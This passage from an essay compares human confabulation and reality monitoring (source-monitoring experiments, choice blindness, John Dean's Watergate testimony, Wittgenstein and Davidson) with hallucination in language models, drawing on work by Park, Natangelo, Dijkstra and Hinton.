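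An agent that persists over time can also learn the wrong lesson. Jane believes that nobody likes her and lives with the consequences, even though she meets plenty of friendly people. Because she remembers each meeting as unfriendly, every year gives her more apparent evidence that she was right. Continuity helps a person correct errors only if she remembers events fairly accurately, and otherwise it preserves the errors and adds to them.

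Language models can also learn from their mistakes to some extent. Training corrects a model's errors, and the corrections last because they are in the weights. Park notes that companies also collect failures that users run into and add them to later training data. In the mountain path example, the company could therefore play the part of the man who remembers. But the model gets the correction only in the next round of training, and not as a memory of having told someone that the path was open.

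### Two applications to language models

Park applies the memory view to models most directly. He starts from a distinction in psychology between explicit memory, which covers facts and events that people can recall and describe, and implicit memory, which covers habits and skills such as riding a bicycle. Explicit memory depends heavily on the hippocampus, a brain structure that can store an event after a single exposure. Habits form slowly, through repetition and correcting errors. Park argues that language models learn the way people form habits, because their weights change in small steps over an enormous number of examples. In his view, even a model's factual knowledge is more like a habit than an explicit memory.

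He attributes hallucination to this. He argues that people can often tell what they know from what they don't because they keep track of where their knowledge came from and the circumstances in which they acquired it. Models lack this "episodic metadata", as he calls it, so they can't tell the difference in this way and should be expected to invent things. He doesn't think the usual remedy, a search tool that puts stored documents into the context window, would be enough. A model with such a tool has no information about what is in its store until the software retrieves it, whereas a person often senses that they know a name before they can recall it.

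Park's evidence for the link is thin, consisting of a handful of failures by ChatGPT-5. In one, the model correctly said that a building in the video game StarCraft costs 200 units of gas. When a user then asked a question that assumed the cost was 150, the model made up a justification for the wrong figure. The model had the right fact but didn't use it. A note of where it had learned the fact might have made it more confident, but the note might just as easily have gone unused. Park grants that recent models do very well at correcting themselves and stating their confidence. He regards this as a learned pattern rather than real self-knowledge, but the studies he cites for this date from 2022 to 2024, and a learned pattern could still track what a model knows.

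Park's design for an artificial explicit memory shows the gap more clearly. The system turns each experience into a code with only a few active entries, and strengthens the links between entries that are active together. It can then complete a memory from part of it. To do this, it multiplies the partial code *S* by a table of links *A* and keeps the strongest results, which gives the retrieved code, written σ(*AS*).

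A simplified version has four entries, for Rome, dinner, Anna and Paul. A woman has dinner in Rome with Anna one year and with Paul the next, and each dinner adds 1 to the link between every pair of entries it involves. When she later thinks of dinner in Rome, Anna's and Paul's entries each receive 1 from "Rome" and 1 from "dinner", for a total of 2. If the system keeps both, she recalls a dinner with Anna and Paul together, which never happened. To prevent such blends, Park requires that similar experiences get codes that overlap less than the experiences do.

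That would keep the two dinners separate, but it wouldn't show whether either was real. Park lists eight requirements, including storage after one exposure, completion from a partial cue and gradual forgetting. None requires the system to record whether it perceived an event, heard about it or imagined it, and Park leaves open what information should go into the memory. A system could therefore meet all eight requirements and still be unable to tell a dinner it had witnessed from one it had made up.

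*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) is more explicit about sources. Natangelo, a doctor in Milan, proposes a test of whether an AI system remains the same conversational partner over time. To pass, a system would have to remember important facts, keep its goals, correct its own errors, stay consistent in its views and manner, and stick to its role. Remembering facts includes placing them correctly in time and preserving the context in which the system learned them. The proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements.

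Natangelo's account of self-correction comes close to the argument from consequences. In an invented example, a user has told an assistant that he has favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. He reports pain when urinating, and the assistant suggests aspirin, which carries a warning for people with the condition. When he objects, the assistant suggests nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic with a similar warning. The assistant had the correction available but didn't apply it to the next answer. Natangelo says that expressions of doubt also tend not to last, so a model may express uncertainty about a claim and then state it confidently a few turns later.

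Natangelo compares such systems to patients with Korsakoff syndrome, such as C, the man in the London hospital, but only in how they function. Even so, the comparison suggests too simple a link between memory loss and confabulation, since some people with severe amnesia confabulate and others just say they don't remember. His test also concerns whether a system stays the same, which overlaps only partly with whether it is right. A system could retain every correction and keep its goals and role for years, yet still repeat a falsehood that nobody had pointed out.

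### Continuity or a record of sources

Both papers combine being a single system that lasts with having information about where its claims came from, but a system can have one without the other.

People can remember a scene without remembering where it came from. In the "lost in the mall" experiments, which Michaelian discusses, healthy adults imagine an episode that supposedly happened to them, such as getting lost in a shopping centre as a child. Some later take it for a real memory. Their memory is continuous and they have kept the scene, but they no longer realise that they imagined it. Michaelian therefore treats this as a failure to monitor the scene's source, not as the kind of breakdown SD suffered.

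Bernecker gives an example in which an accurate memory isn't enough for knowledge. Jill learned years ago that John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. As a joke, her friends show her convincing but misleading evidence that it was 1964. Bernecker says that she still remembers the right year but no longer knows it, because she can't rule out what her friends have told her. If she also remembered reading the date in several history books, she could weigh that against their evidence.

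A record of sources can also help someone who has no memory of the events. Suppose a doctor is reading the notes of a patient she has never met. She reads that a specialist confirmed his penicillin allergy with a skin test in March, and that his mother thinks he once reacted badly to aspirin as a baby. The doctor can tell which claim has better support, although she witnessed neither the test nor the reaction.

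A defender of continuity can fairly reply that the doctor still depends on it. Somebody had to record the result of the skin test when it happened, and the notes had to survive unaltered. The doctor also learned over many years that a skin test is better evidence than a parent's recollection. So an unbroken chain must connect the event to the present claim, as Martin and Deutscher thought, and whoever uses the record must know how to weigh sources. But the chain can pass through written records and several people. The example shows that whoever judges a claim need not have been present at the event, though it doesn't show that a system with no lasting memory could learn to weigh sources.

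A language model already has a kind of continuity within a single conversation, because its earlier replies stay in the context window. Markers in the window show who wrote each message, but not whether the model had good grounds for an earlier reply or was guessing. A longer window would hold more of the conversation but still lack that information.

Developers could store the information, for instance by noting the source of each claim, but such notes can be wrong. If Kent's hypnotist had also given him a clear picture of the road and the sound of the brakes, he would have had a detailed but false record of seeing the accident himself. Anyone who relies on a record of sources also has to judge whether to believe it.

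## The view that a monitoring process provides the check

On the monitoring view, the body and memory supply evidence about where a thought came from, and a separate process weighs it. Someone with good evidence can therefore still misjudge a thought's source if the process works badly, while a system with quite different evidence might do well if its process works. Psychologists have been testing this view for more than forty years, though many of the most careful experiments concern faint stripes on a screen rather than memories of everyday events.

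### Working out where a memory came from

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out the theory in "Reality Monitoring" (1981). They started from the fact that imagining something leaves a memory, as experiencing it does. A woman who rehearses a difficult phone call in her head and then makes it later has to tell the two memories apart. Johnson and other colleagues later extended the theory to memories from every kind of source and called it the source monitoring framework.

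Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023), in *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, summarise the monitoring view's main claim, that a memory has no label giving its source. People infer the source from how much sensory detail and information about time and place the memory contains, and from whether it has traces of the mental work that produced it. Memories of real events tend to have more detail and context, and fewer traces of mental work, than memories of imagined ones.

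Suppose Ravi is on a train and can't tell whether he locked his back door that morning or only meant to. He remembers the key sticking and the cold of the handle, which suggests he did it. He remembers hearing the neighbour's radio as he turned the key, which places the memory on that morning. He doesn't remember going through a list of things to do before leaving, which he would expect to remember if he had only planned to lock the door. He decides he locked it.

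Any of these cues could mislead him. He has turned that key many times, so he can picture it sticking without having touched it today. He might also have locked the door so absent-mindedly that he remembers no details. The radio is probably his best evidence, because he would have had little reason to include it if he had only lain in bed imagining locking the door. The theory also explains the "lost in the mall" errors, since when people imagine an episode in enough detail, their memory of it takes on the features of a real one.

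Brain scans give the theory some support. Kensinger and Schacter, in *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task*, had 16 people read the names of objects and picture each one. People then saw a photograph of the object for half of the names. Later, in a scanner, they read the names again and said whether they had seen the photograph. Areas that process vision were more active when people said yes, and areas that researchers associate with thinking about oneself were more active when they said no. People therefore seem to have based their answers on the kind of information that each name brought back.

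In *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring*, Turner, Simons and colleagues (2008) looked for the process that judges where a memory came from. They gave 16 people clues such as "A farm animal: C". Sometimes the word "cow" appeared above the clue, and sometimes people thought of it themselves. Afterwards they said whether they had seen or imagined each word, or which of two lists it came from. The outer parts of the very front of the brain were active in both tasks. An area nearer the midline was active only when people judged the source of words they had imagined. When they wrongly claimed to have seen such a word, an area further back was less active than usual.

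The location is less certain than these results suggest. Lavallé and colleagues combined nine scanning studies of reality monitoring, with 172 healthy people between them. The midline area at the front appeared only under a lenient statistical test. Under a strict one, which allows for the huge number of places in the brain where a difference could turn up by chance, the only remaining result involved connections from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. However, Lavallé and colleagues left out studies that had examined only an area chosen in advance, and much of the evidence for the midline area comes from those. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating the area improved people's reality monitoring, which is better evidence of a cause than any scan. (Schnider's proposal of a reality filter just above the eyes comes from patients.)

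### When imagination adds to what people see

People face the same problem with what they seem to see in the present. Nadine Dijkstra, a neuroscientist at University College London who mainly studies this problem, writes in *How our brain distinguishes imagination and reality* (2023) that the more researchers learn about imagination, the more puzzling it is that people don't confuse it with reality more often.

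In the classic 1910 experiment, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a certain spot on a wall while she secretly projected images of the same objects there. Nobody noticed the projections, and people took what they saw to be their own imagination, a mistake now known as the Perky effect. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. One reason, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is it real or imagined?* (2023), is that some researchers tested the same people many times, and people who guess what a test is about tend to change their answers.

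Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by giving each person only one trial with a real image. They recruited 400 people online and kept 272, excluding most of the others because they couldn't see the images well enough in a separate test. People imagined stripes tilted to the left or right while they watched flickering visual noise, and rated how vivid their mental image was from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, real stripes slowly appeared in the noise until they were just about visible. The real stripes tilted the same way as the imagined ones for 146 people and the opposite way for the other 126. Dijkstra and Fleming then asked everyone whether there had really been stripes on the screen.

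The experiment tested three hypotheses. If the brain keeps seeing and imagining separate, it shouldn't matter which stripes people imagine. If it discounts whatever they intend to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, people should miss real stripes more often when they match the imagined ones. If it adds the two signals and treats the total as real when it passes a threshold, people should report matching stripes more often. When the real stripes matched the imagined ones, 41% of people reported them, compared with 25% when they didn't match. In the matching group, people who judged the stripes real rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid (3.12 against 2.16), apparently because the real stripes made their imagination seem stronger.

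In the model that fits these results, a person judges the stripes real if *V* + *X* > *T*, where *V* is the strength of the imagined signal, *X* is the strength of the signal from the screen and *T* is the threshold. In their simulations, Dijkstra and Fleming set *T* at 2.5, the average strength of people's imagery. The table leaves out the random variation in the full model and gives both signals equal weight.

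| What happens | Signal for left-tilted stripes | Signal for right-tilted stripes | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| She imagines left-tilted stripes and the screen shows only noise | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 | Imagined, correctly |
| She imagines left-tilted stripes and the screen shows them too | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 | Real, correctly |
| She imagines left-tilted stripes and the screen shows right-tilted ones | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Imagined, wrongly |
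| She imagines left-tilted stripes very vividly and the screen shows only noise | 2.8 + 0 = 2.8 | 0 | Real, wrongly |

If the brain discounted what she meant to imagine, the second total would be 1 − 2 = −1 and she would miss the stripes. In the model she correctly reports them, but partly by luck, since the faint signal crossed the threshold only because her imagination added to it.

When asked about their imagery, people might have misunderstood the question and rated the real stripes instead. To rule this out, Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment that showed only noise on the last trial. They kept recruiting until 40 people had reported stripes that weren't there, which took a final sample of 339. Those who reported stripes had rated their imagery at 2.8 on average, compared with 2.29 for everyone else.

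The model fits differences between individuals less well. When the screen showed only noise, people whose imagery had been vivid on earlier trials were more likely to report stripes, as the model predicts. But when it showed matching stripes, the people who wrongly dismissed them as imagined also tended to have had more vivid imagery on earlier trials. If everyone used the same threshold, people with more vivid imagery should have made this mistake less often, because their totals would have been higher. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to find a threshold that separates imagination from reality. That would explain both results if some people set it too low and others too high.

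They also use a shifting threshold to explain Perky's result, although they think the result may have been a fluke of a small sample. People in 1910 had little reason to suspect a hidden projector, so they may have needed a much stronger signal before they believed something was there. That's plausible, but a threshold that can move in either direction can explain almost any result unless researchers measure it separately.

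Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021) had already partly done so in *Mistaking imagination for reality*. In their first experiment, with 96 people, imagining stripes raised correct reports of them by 6 percentage points and false reports by 11. In the second, they told 98 people that stripes would appear on either 20% or 80% of trials. People reported stripes much more readily when they expected them, so expectations do shift the threshold for reporting. But imagining the stripes had a similar effect at both rates, and there was no sign of Perky's result at 20%. Perky's volunteers presumably expected nothing at all, so the explanation may still be right, but it remains a guess.

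These findings also limit how well the account of self-touch applies to imagination. When a woman taps her own palm, her brain predicts the touch and discounts it. The people in these experiments intended to imagine stripes and knew which way they tilted, yet their brains didn't seem to discount the mental image. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that this is because a self-made touch can be as strong as one from outside, whereas mental images are usually too weak to need discounting.

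### Brain scans of the threshold

In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (*Neuron*, 2025), Dijkstra and colleagues then looked for the combined signal in the brain. According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination*, they scanned 26 people. The participants imagined tilted stripes and said whether real ones were on the screen, as they were half the time. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, reflected seeing and imagining combined. From trial to trial, it predicted whether people would call the stripes real, even when they were only imagining them.

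Activity in areas nearer the front of the brain matched the final yes-or-no answer. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, the researchers think one of these areas, the anterior insula, compares the fusiform signal with the threshold. The scans can't show that the signal causes the judgement. Dijkstra told the magazine that her group plans to test this by stimulating the fusiform gyrus, which is technically very difficult.

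She also said that plausibility probably matters. Someone who vividly imagines a pink elephant still won't believe it is there, because pink elephants don't exist. Signal strength alone therefore can't explain why people reject a vivid image. They must also use what they know about the world, and experiments with stripes on a screen hardly test that knowledge.

It is also unclear whether the brain has a separate monitor in any strong sense. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, describe the *Neuron* result as higher brain regions monitoring specific signals in the fusiform gyrus. But if those regions only check whether a signal is strong enough, they do very little monitoring. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *How does your brain know what's real?*, contrast theories in which the brain relies mainly on vividness with Lau's theory, in which it has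 a dedicated signal for whether something is real. They reanalysed scans of people seeing and imagining objects, and found areas, including one in the prefrontal cortex near the midline, whose activity differed between the two whatever the object was. This is an early result from a conference poster, and the group, which includes Dijkstra, presents it as a starting point for testing the theories against each other.

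### Confidence follows the mistake

If people knew that imagining stripes makes them see stripes, they would be less confident when they saw stripes they were imagining, just as they are less sure of a figure seen in fog. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) tested this in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, with 102 people and then with another 111. Each person looked for stripes while imagining the same stripes, different ones or none, and rated their confidence in every answer.

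People were again more inclined to report stripes when they were imagining the same stripes, but they were no less confident in those reports, and in the second experiment they were slightly more confident. Conventional statistical tests gave mixed results across the two experiments. Results were clearer from fitting a model of how people set their standards for "sure" and "unsure". In both experiments, these standards had shifted along with the mistake. So asking someone whether she is sure won't reveal this kind of error, because the signal that misled her also makes her feel sure.

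People did better when the researchers asked them about the task as a whole. After the second experiment, they rated how imagining the same stripes had affected their answers, on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 meant it had made them much more likely to report stripes. The average was 68. So they knew about the tendency in general but didn't use that knowledge on individual trials. Their ratings also weren't clearly related to how much imagining had affected them. In the 2021 experiments, by contrast, the effect was largest among people who said imagining had influenced them.

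General knowledge of this kind can still be useful. A birdwatcher who knows she tends to see the species she hopes for can make it a rule to look twice, even though each sighting feels certain.

### Why no single cue is enough

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain why the brain would have this problem. They argue that imagination is useful because it lets people work out what would happen in a hypothetical situation. Someone who has never eaten tea-flavoured jelly can imagine it and get a fair idea of whether she would like it. To do this, she has to use what she has learned from tasting real food.

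Brain scans and recordings from single cells suggest that people imagine with the same system they use to perceive. The brain could instead keep a second copy of the whole system just for imagining. The two would never get mixed up, but the copy would need everything the original had learned, which would be very wasteful. The brain could also copy only what it needed for the occasion, such as the taste of tea, but Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea compare this to photographing the screen of a video game. The photograph shows where everything is, but not the rules that determine what happens next. Imagining with the perceptual system itself makes people's predictions as good as their experience allows, but it also means that similar brain activity can come from tasting the jelly or from imagining it.

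Sensory detail is not a sure way to tell real experiences from imagined ones, because people sometimes imagine such detail too. A person who wants to know whether a couch will fit through a door doesn't need to imagine its colour. But someone who has fallen ill after a meal should remember exactly how it looked and tasted, so that she can avoid similar food. People also imagine details that they don't need, including the colour of the couch.

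The brain could also use control to tell imagination from perception, because people usually choose what they imagine but not what they see. However, images sometimes come to mind involuntarily, and people also exercise some control over perception when they direct their attention to something real. Detail and control are useful evidence, but neither separates imagination from reality in every case. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea conclude that the brain needs a flexible process that weighs several cues and adjusts to the task.

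The paper presents no new data, and its argument assumes that brains avoid waste. It also doesn't show that the weighing happens in one place. But it gives a good reason to expect even a healthy brain to make mistakes, because a system that uses the same machinery to perceive and to imagine has only imperfect signs of which it is doing.

### A monitor that learns

Johnson's theory and the threshold model do not explain how the brain learns which cues to trust. In *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (2019), Samuel Gershman takes a possible answer from machine learning, where engineers can train two neural networks against each other. The generator produces imitations, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator estimates how likely each picture in a mixture of real pictures and imitations is to be real. The discriminator learns from its mistakes, and the generator learns from the imitations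 that the discriminator identifies.

Gershman proposes that the brain contains something similar. The visual system generates much of what people seem to see, and an area at the front of the brain, roughly where Turner and colleagues found activity for imagined words, acts as the discriminator. Whatever the discriminator accepts seems real to the person. In his example, a person looking at bathroom wallpaper seems to see the pattern clearly even at the edges of her vision, where her eyes pick up little detail, because her brain fills it in convincingly. She is just as certain that the wallpaper continues behind her head, but she doesn't seem to see it there. So the strength of a person's belief doesn't fully explain why an experience seems real.

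Suppose that experiences with a certain amount of detail come from the senses *r* times for every *g* times that the brain generates them. The best possible discriminator would give such an experience a probability of *r*/(*r* + *g*) of being real. If *r* is 8 and *g* is 2, the probability is 0.8. As the generator improves, the mixture of features in its output approaches that of real experience. Eventually *r* equals *g* for every kind of experience, so the probability is always 0.5 and the discriminator can only guess. On this account, people can tell imagination from reality partly because their imagination doesn't fully reproduce real experience.

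The same framework could explain how delusions arise. A faulty generator would produce strange experiences, and a faulty discriminator would accept them as real. Gershman calls his discussion speculative and says nobody yet knows how brain cells could carry out this kind of learning. The brain also lacks the labels that engineers use to train a discriminator. Their software has a record of which pictures are real and uses it to correct the discriminator's mistakes, but a brain has no such record of which experiences it generated. The nerve pathways a signal came along may provide some of this information, but if it were always available, the brain wouldn't need a discriminator.

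### Could any hardware do this?

In these accounts, a monitor needs signals from at least two sources, a feature that tends to differ between them, and a way to learn how reliably that feature distinguishes them. It doesn't need to be made of living cells. Discriminators, which engineers train to separate real pictures from generated ones, already meet this description. They have no body or memory of their own past, although they depend on people to supply and label the real pictures. Their skill is narrow, but it counts against the strongest version of the bodily view, which holds that a body is indispensable.

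Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea's argument also weakens Birhane and McGann's objection that a single process produces all of a model's statements, accurate or not. People perceive and imagine with the same machinery but can usually tell which they are doing.

A person's monitor mostly separates what she perceived from what she imagined. A language model generates every word of its answers, so its monitor would instead have to separate answers based on something it learned well, or on a document in its context window, from answers that only sound likely. The theory allows for such a monitor but does not show that any model has one.

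### Whether the cues depend on a body

A supporter of the bodily view can reply that a monitor is useless without evidence, and that in Johnson's theory the evidence comes from the body. Ravi remembers the cold handle because he has a hand, and he heard the radio because he was standing in his kitchen. Lavallé and colleagues' results seem to support this argument. They also combined twelve studies of self-monitoring, in which people judge, for example, whether a movement they see on a screen is their own. One part of the cerebellum was active in both these and the reality monitoring studies, the same part that Blakemore and colleagues associated with predicting one's own touch. Lavallé and colleagues suggest that the brain marks what it produces itself and that this mark lasts in memory.

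The evidence for this is weak, because the overlap disappeared under the strict statistical test. The cerebellum also helps people anticipate the next word in a sentence, so activity there may have little to do with movement. Gershman adds that people who can't move their eyes can still tell real things from imagined ones, even though they get less information from how a view changes as the eyes move. People can therefore lack one bodily cue and still have the ability, though these people also have their other senses and a lifetime of experience.

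A cue can help separate real items from invented ones if it reliably differs between them, wherever it comes from. Suppose a clerk has filled part of a library catalogue with invented books. A colleague who has never seen any of the books might notice that the invented ones have unusually round page counts, and could then pick out most of the false entries from the text alone.

The objection is right that a system without senses can't use the vividness of seeing, the cue with the most experimental support. Such a system would need another cue, and it may not have one.

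To set a threshold well, a person also needs to sometimes find out what was real. A child who wakes up certain that a dog is in her room can reach for it and find nothing there, but she can also call her father, who tells her she was dreaming.

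## The view that other people and records provide the check

On the social view, adults need other people's corrections as much as the child who dreamed of a dog does. It holds that healthy people often confabulate without feeling themselves do it, and that they stay close to the truth because other people contradict them, written records outlast their memories and tests show they are wrong. Experiments and one famous witness provide the evidence that healthy people confabulate, but the claim that outside checks are essential rests more on philosophy.

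### Reasons for choices people never made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid the photograph across the table and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. Each person saw 15 pairs, and in three of those pairs the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

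People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and interviews afterwards brought the total to no more than 26%. They noticed no more often when the two faces looked very different. Most explained a choice they hadn't made, an effect the researchers call choice blindness. Some mentioned features that only the face they had rejected had. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found them just as detailed, emotional and certain as the others. When the researchers described the trick to people who hadn't noticed anything, 84% thought they would have spotted it.

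Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. The effect isn't limited to faces. Hall (2010) reports that when researchers secretly swapped jams or teas that people had just chosen, people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

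*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue the work of Nisbett and Wilson, who ran the stockings experiment that Bortolotti discusses. The 52 participants preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered. In another Nisbett and Wilson experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Students who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

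Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their own behaviour by applying a theory about what usually causes such behaviour, rather than by looking inward, and that a stranger could apply the same theory. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file. Versions of the file differed in whether the applicant had excellent grades, was attractive, had spilled coffee during her interview or had been in a car accident, and some readers expected to meet her. The readers judged her and then said how much each of these facts had influenced them. Other people, who hadn't seen the file, guessed how such facts would influence someone.

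The researchers measured the real influence of each fact by comparing readers who had received it with readers who hadn't. They scored how well the readers' explanations and the outsiders' guesses matched that influence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For judgements of the applicant's intelligence, the readers scored 0.94 and the outsiders 0.98. For judgements of how likeable she was, the readers scored −0.31, so their explanations tended, if anything, to be backwards. The readers' explanations closely resembled the outsiders' guesses for both. The readers were apparently right about intelligence because it is common knowledge that good grades suggest it, not because they had observed their own thinking. Critics later reanalysed the data and found signs that readers did have some access to their own reasons, so it is safer to conclude that people often lack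 such access than that they always do.

In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient known as P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. P.S. then chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled his speech hadn't seen the snow.

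Gazzaniga concluded that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up explanations for whatever the person does. P.S.'s case is weak evidence for that on its own, because surgery had cut off the speaking half of his brain from information it would normally have. The experiment with faces is better evidence, because its healthy participants had seen both photographs a few seconds earlier.

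### John Dean and the White House tapes

John Dean had stronger reasons to remember accurately than most people have when choosing a photograph. As a lawyer to President Richard Nixon, he had helped hide the White House's part in the 1972 Watergate burglary. In June 1973 he gave a Senate committee a 245-page statement about dozens of meetings. The committee later discovered that Nixon had secretly recorded conversations in his office. The tapes gave researchers an objective way to check Dean's unusually detailed testimony (Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin, 2018).

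In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's testimony with transcripts of two meetings. Dean told the senators that on 15 September 1972 Nixon had asked him to sit down and immediately praised his work, and that he had warned Nixon that the cover-up might unravel. The transcript of the opening contains neither the invitation to sit nor the praise. Nixon complimented Dean later, in striking words that Dean didn't recall. Dean also predicted that nothing would "come crashing down" before the election, which contradicts his claim to have warned Nixon. Neisser thinks that Dean was remembering the meeting as he wished it had gone. He doubts that Dean was lying, because the real conversation was just as damaging to Nixon.

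Dean recalled the meeting of 21 March 1973 more accurately, at least for the first hour, when he gave Nixon a report he had prepared. Nixon said several times at that meeting that he could find a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean told the senators that he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair to say this, but he placed it in a meeting eight days earlier, and the transcript of that earlier meeting contains no such remark.

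Dean was still right about what mattered most. There was a cover-up, and Nixon knew about it and was willing to pay to keep it going. Neisser suggests that Dean's apparent memories of single conversations reflected what many of them had in common. So Dean was rather like Marta, who knew what she usually had for breakfast but not what she had eaten on the morning of her exam. Neisser warns that Dean's vanity and the importance of the occasion probably made him rebuild the past more than most people would, but the process itself is ordinary. In *Ciara Greene on the quirks and complexities of human episodic memory*, an interview by Middlebrooks (2025), the memory researcher Ciara Greene says that people reconstruct their memories and that errors are a side effect.

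### Hinton's comparison

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks that language models and people confabulate in the same way. *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of neural networks, transcribes a talk in which Hinton said of models' confabulations that "they are exactly what people do, we do it all the time". Hinton's example was Marcus, who had said that models stitch together text from the web. Hinton replied that models store weights, not text, and that Marcus was therefore making up an account of how they work.

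That is a poor example, because a critic who has reasons for a false theory is just mistaken, like Sylvia about her stockings. Marcus replies that a model claimed he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta, and that he has never met anyone who would invent something so outlandish except as a joke. Patients such as C do invent such things, but Marcus's point holds for most healthy people. He also argues that two systems can make similar errors for different reasons.

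Dean is a much better example for Hinton. He filled gaps with plausible material, believed it and gave it in confident detail. A model's confabulations look the same from outside. But Dean was piecing together meetings he had attended, and even his errors depended on what had happened in them. He put Nixon's offer to find a million dollars in the wrong meeting, but Nixon did make the offer. The comparison weakens the argument that models can't have any real knowledge because they confabulate, since Dean confabulated and knew a great deal. It doesn't show that models are as good as people at telling what they know from what they have made up.

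In an interview with the comedian Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton also made the broader claim that a model understands what people say in much the same way as people do. Even if he is right, a model could lack epistemic grounding, as C did.

### Seeming right and being right

None of the people in these experiments could have found their mistakes by thinking harder about how sure they were. The researchers knew about the mistakes because they had the other photograph, the second picture or the tape. Two philosophers argued that the limits of human memory are not the only reason speakers depend on an outside check.

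In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain private sensation. Each time he writes "S" again, he has only his own impression that the sensation is the same as before. He has no way to discover that this impression is wrong, so whatever seems right to him will count as right. Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to call the entry right, because a standard has to be something a person can fail to meet.

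Wittgenstein also describes someone who tries to check his memory of a train's departure time by picturing the timetable. If the picture comes from the same memory, it can't confirm that memory. He compares this to buying several copies of the same newspaper to check that its report is true. Dean did something similar when Senator Howard Baker asked him to go over the September meeting again. He referred to his written statement and repeated its account almost exactly, so the two accounts agreed because they came from the same source.

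Wittgenstein's main concern was how words get their meaning, and philosophers still dispute what his diary example proves. A. J. Ayer objected that every check ends in something a person simply has to recognise. A traveller who looks up a printed timetable has to trust her eyes, and one who asks a friend has to trust that she understood the answer. Bernecker similarly points out that people can confirm one memory only by relying on another. Ayer is right that no check is completely secure. But the times in the printed timetable didn't come from the traveller's memory, so they can reveal a mistake that her mental picture of the timetable can't. The timetable is also an independent check that doesn't require another person.

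Donald Davidson argued that other people are indispensable for a different reason. In "Rational Animals" (1982) and later essays, he set out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. To believe something, a creature has to grasp that its belief could be false.
2. So it needs the idea of how things are, as distinct from how they seem to it.
3. A creature alone with its own reactions has nothing that could give it this idea.
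4. Two creatures can react to the same thing and to each other's reactions. When those reactions differ, there is room for the idea that one of them has got the thing wrong.
5. They can fully share that idea only by communicating, so belief and the concept of truth depend on language.

Suppose a father and his small daughter are looking at a fox, and she says "dog". He shakes his head and says "fox". Each can see that the other is responding to the same animal. His correction shows her that her word can fail to fit the animal. Davidson called this arrangement triangulation, because the child, the father and the fox form a triangle. He thought it also explains why her word is about the fox and not the light reaching her eyes, since the fox is the cause she and her father share.

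The third step is the weakest, because a toddler seems to learn this by reaching for a toy and missing. Davidson would answer that changing what one does isn't the same as understanding that one was wrong. A thermostat responds to differences too, and it has no idea of error. But the toddler's surprise seems to be more than that kind of response, and Davidson gives no decisive reason to deny that she is beginning to grasp the idea. Even if his argument succeeds, it explains only how people come to have the concept of truth, and having that concept doesn't ensure that what they say is accurate. Dean had it and had talked to other people all his life, but he still described the September meeting wrongly.

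### Where people are reliable

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they deliberately chose experimental situations in which they expected people to misreport what influenced them. They also accept that people know a great deal about themselves, including facts about their past, what they are paying attention to and what they are feeling. In their view, people have poor access to the processes that produce their judgements, but good access to many of the results. For example, a woman who is wrong about why she likes a pair of stockings can still be right that she likes them.

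People are also more reliable about what is in front of them when they have a reason to look. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most of their volunteers would have spotted the switches immediately if they had been asked to detect them. They point out that someone who reaches for a bottle of beer very seldom ends up holding a glass of milk, so people normally have little need to check. Healthy people therefore seem to confabulate mainly about their reasons, their motives and the finer details of the past. Like the two who took the Confabulation Battery, they seldom confabulate about the date or where they are.

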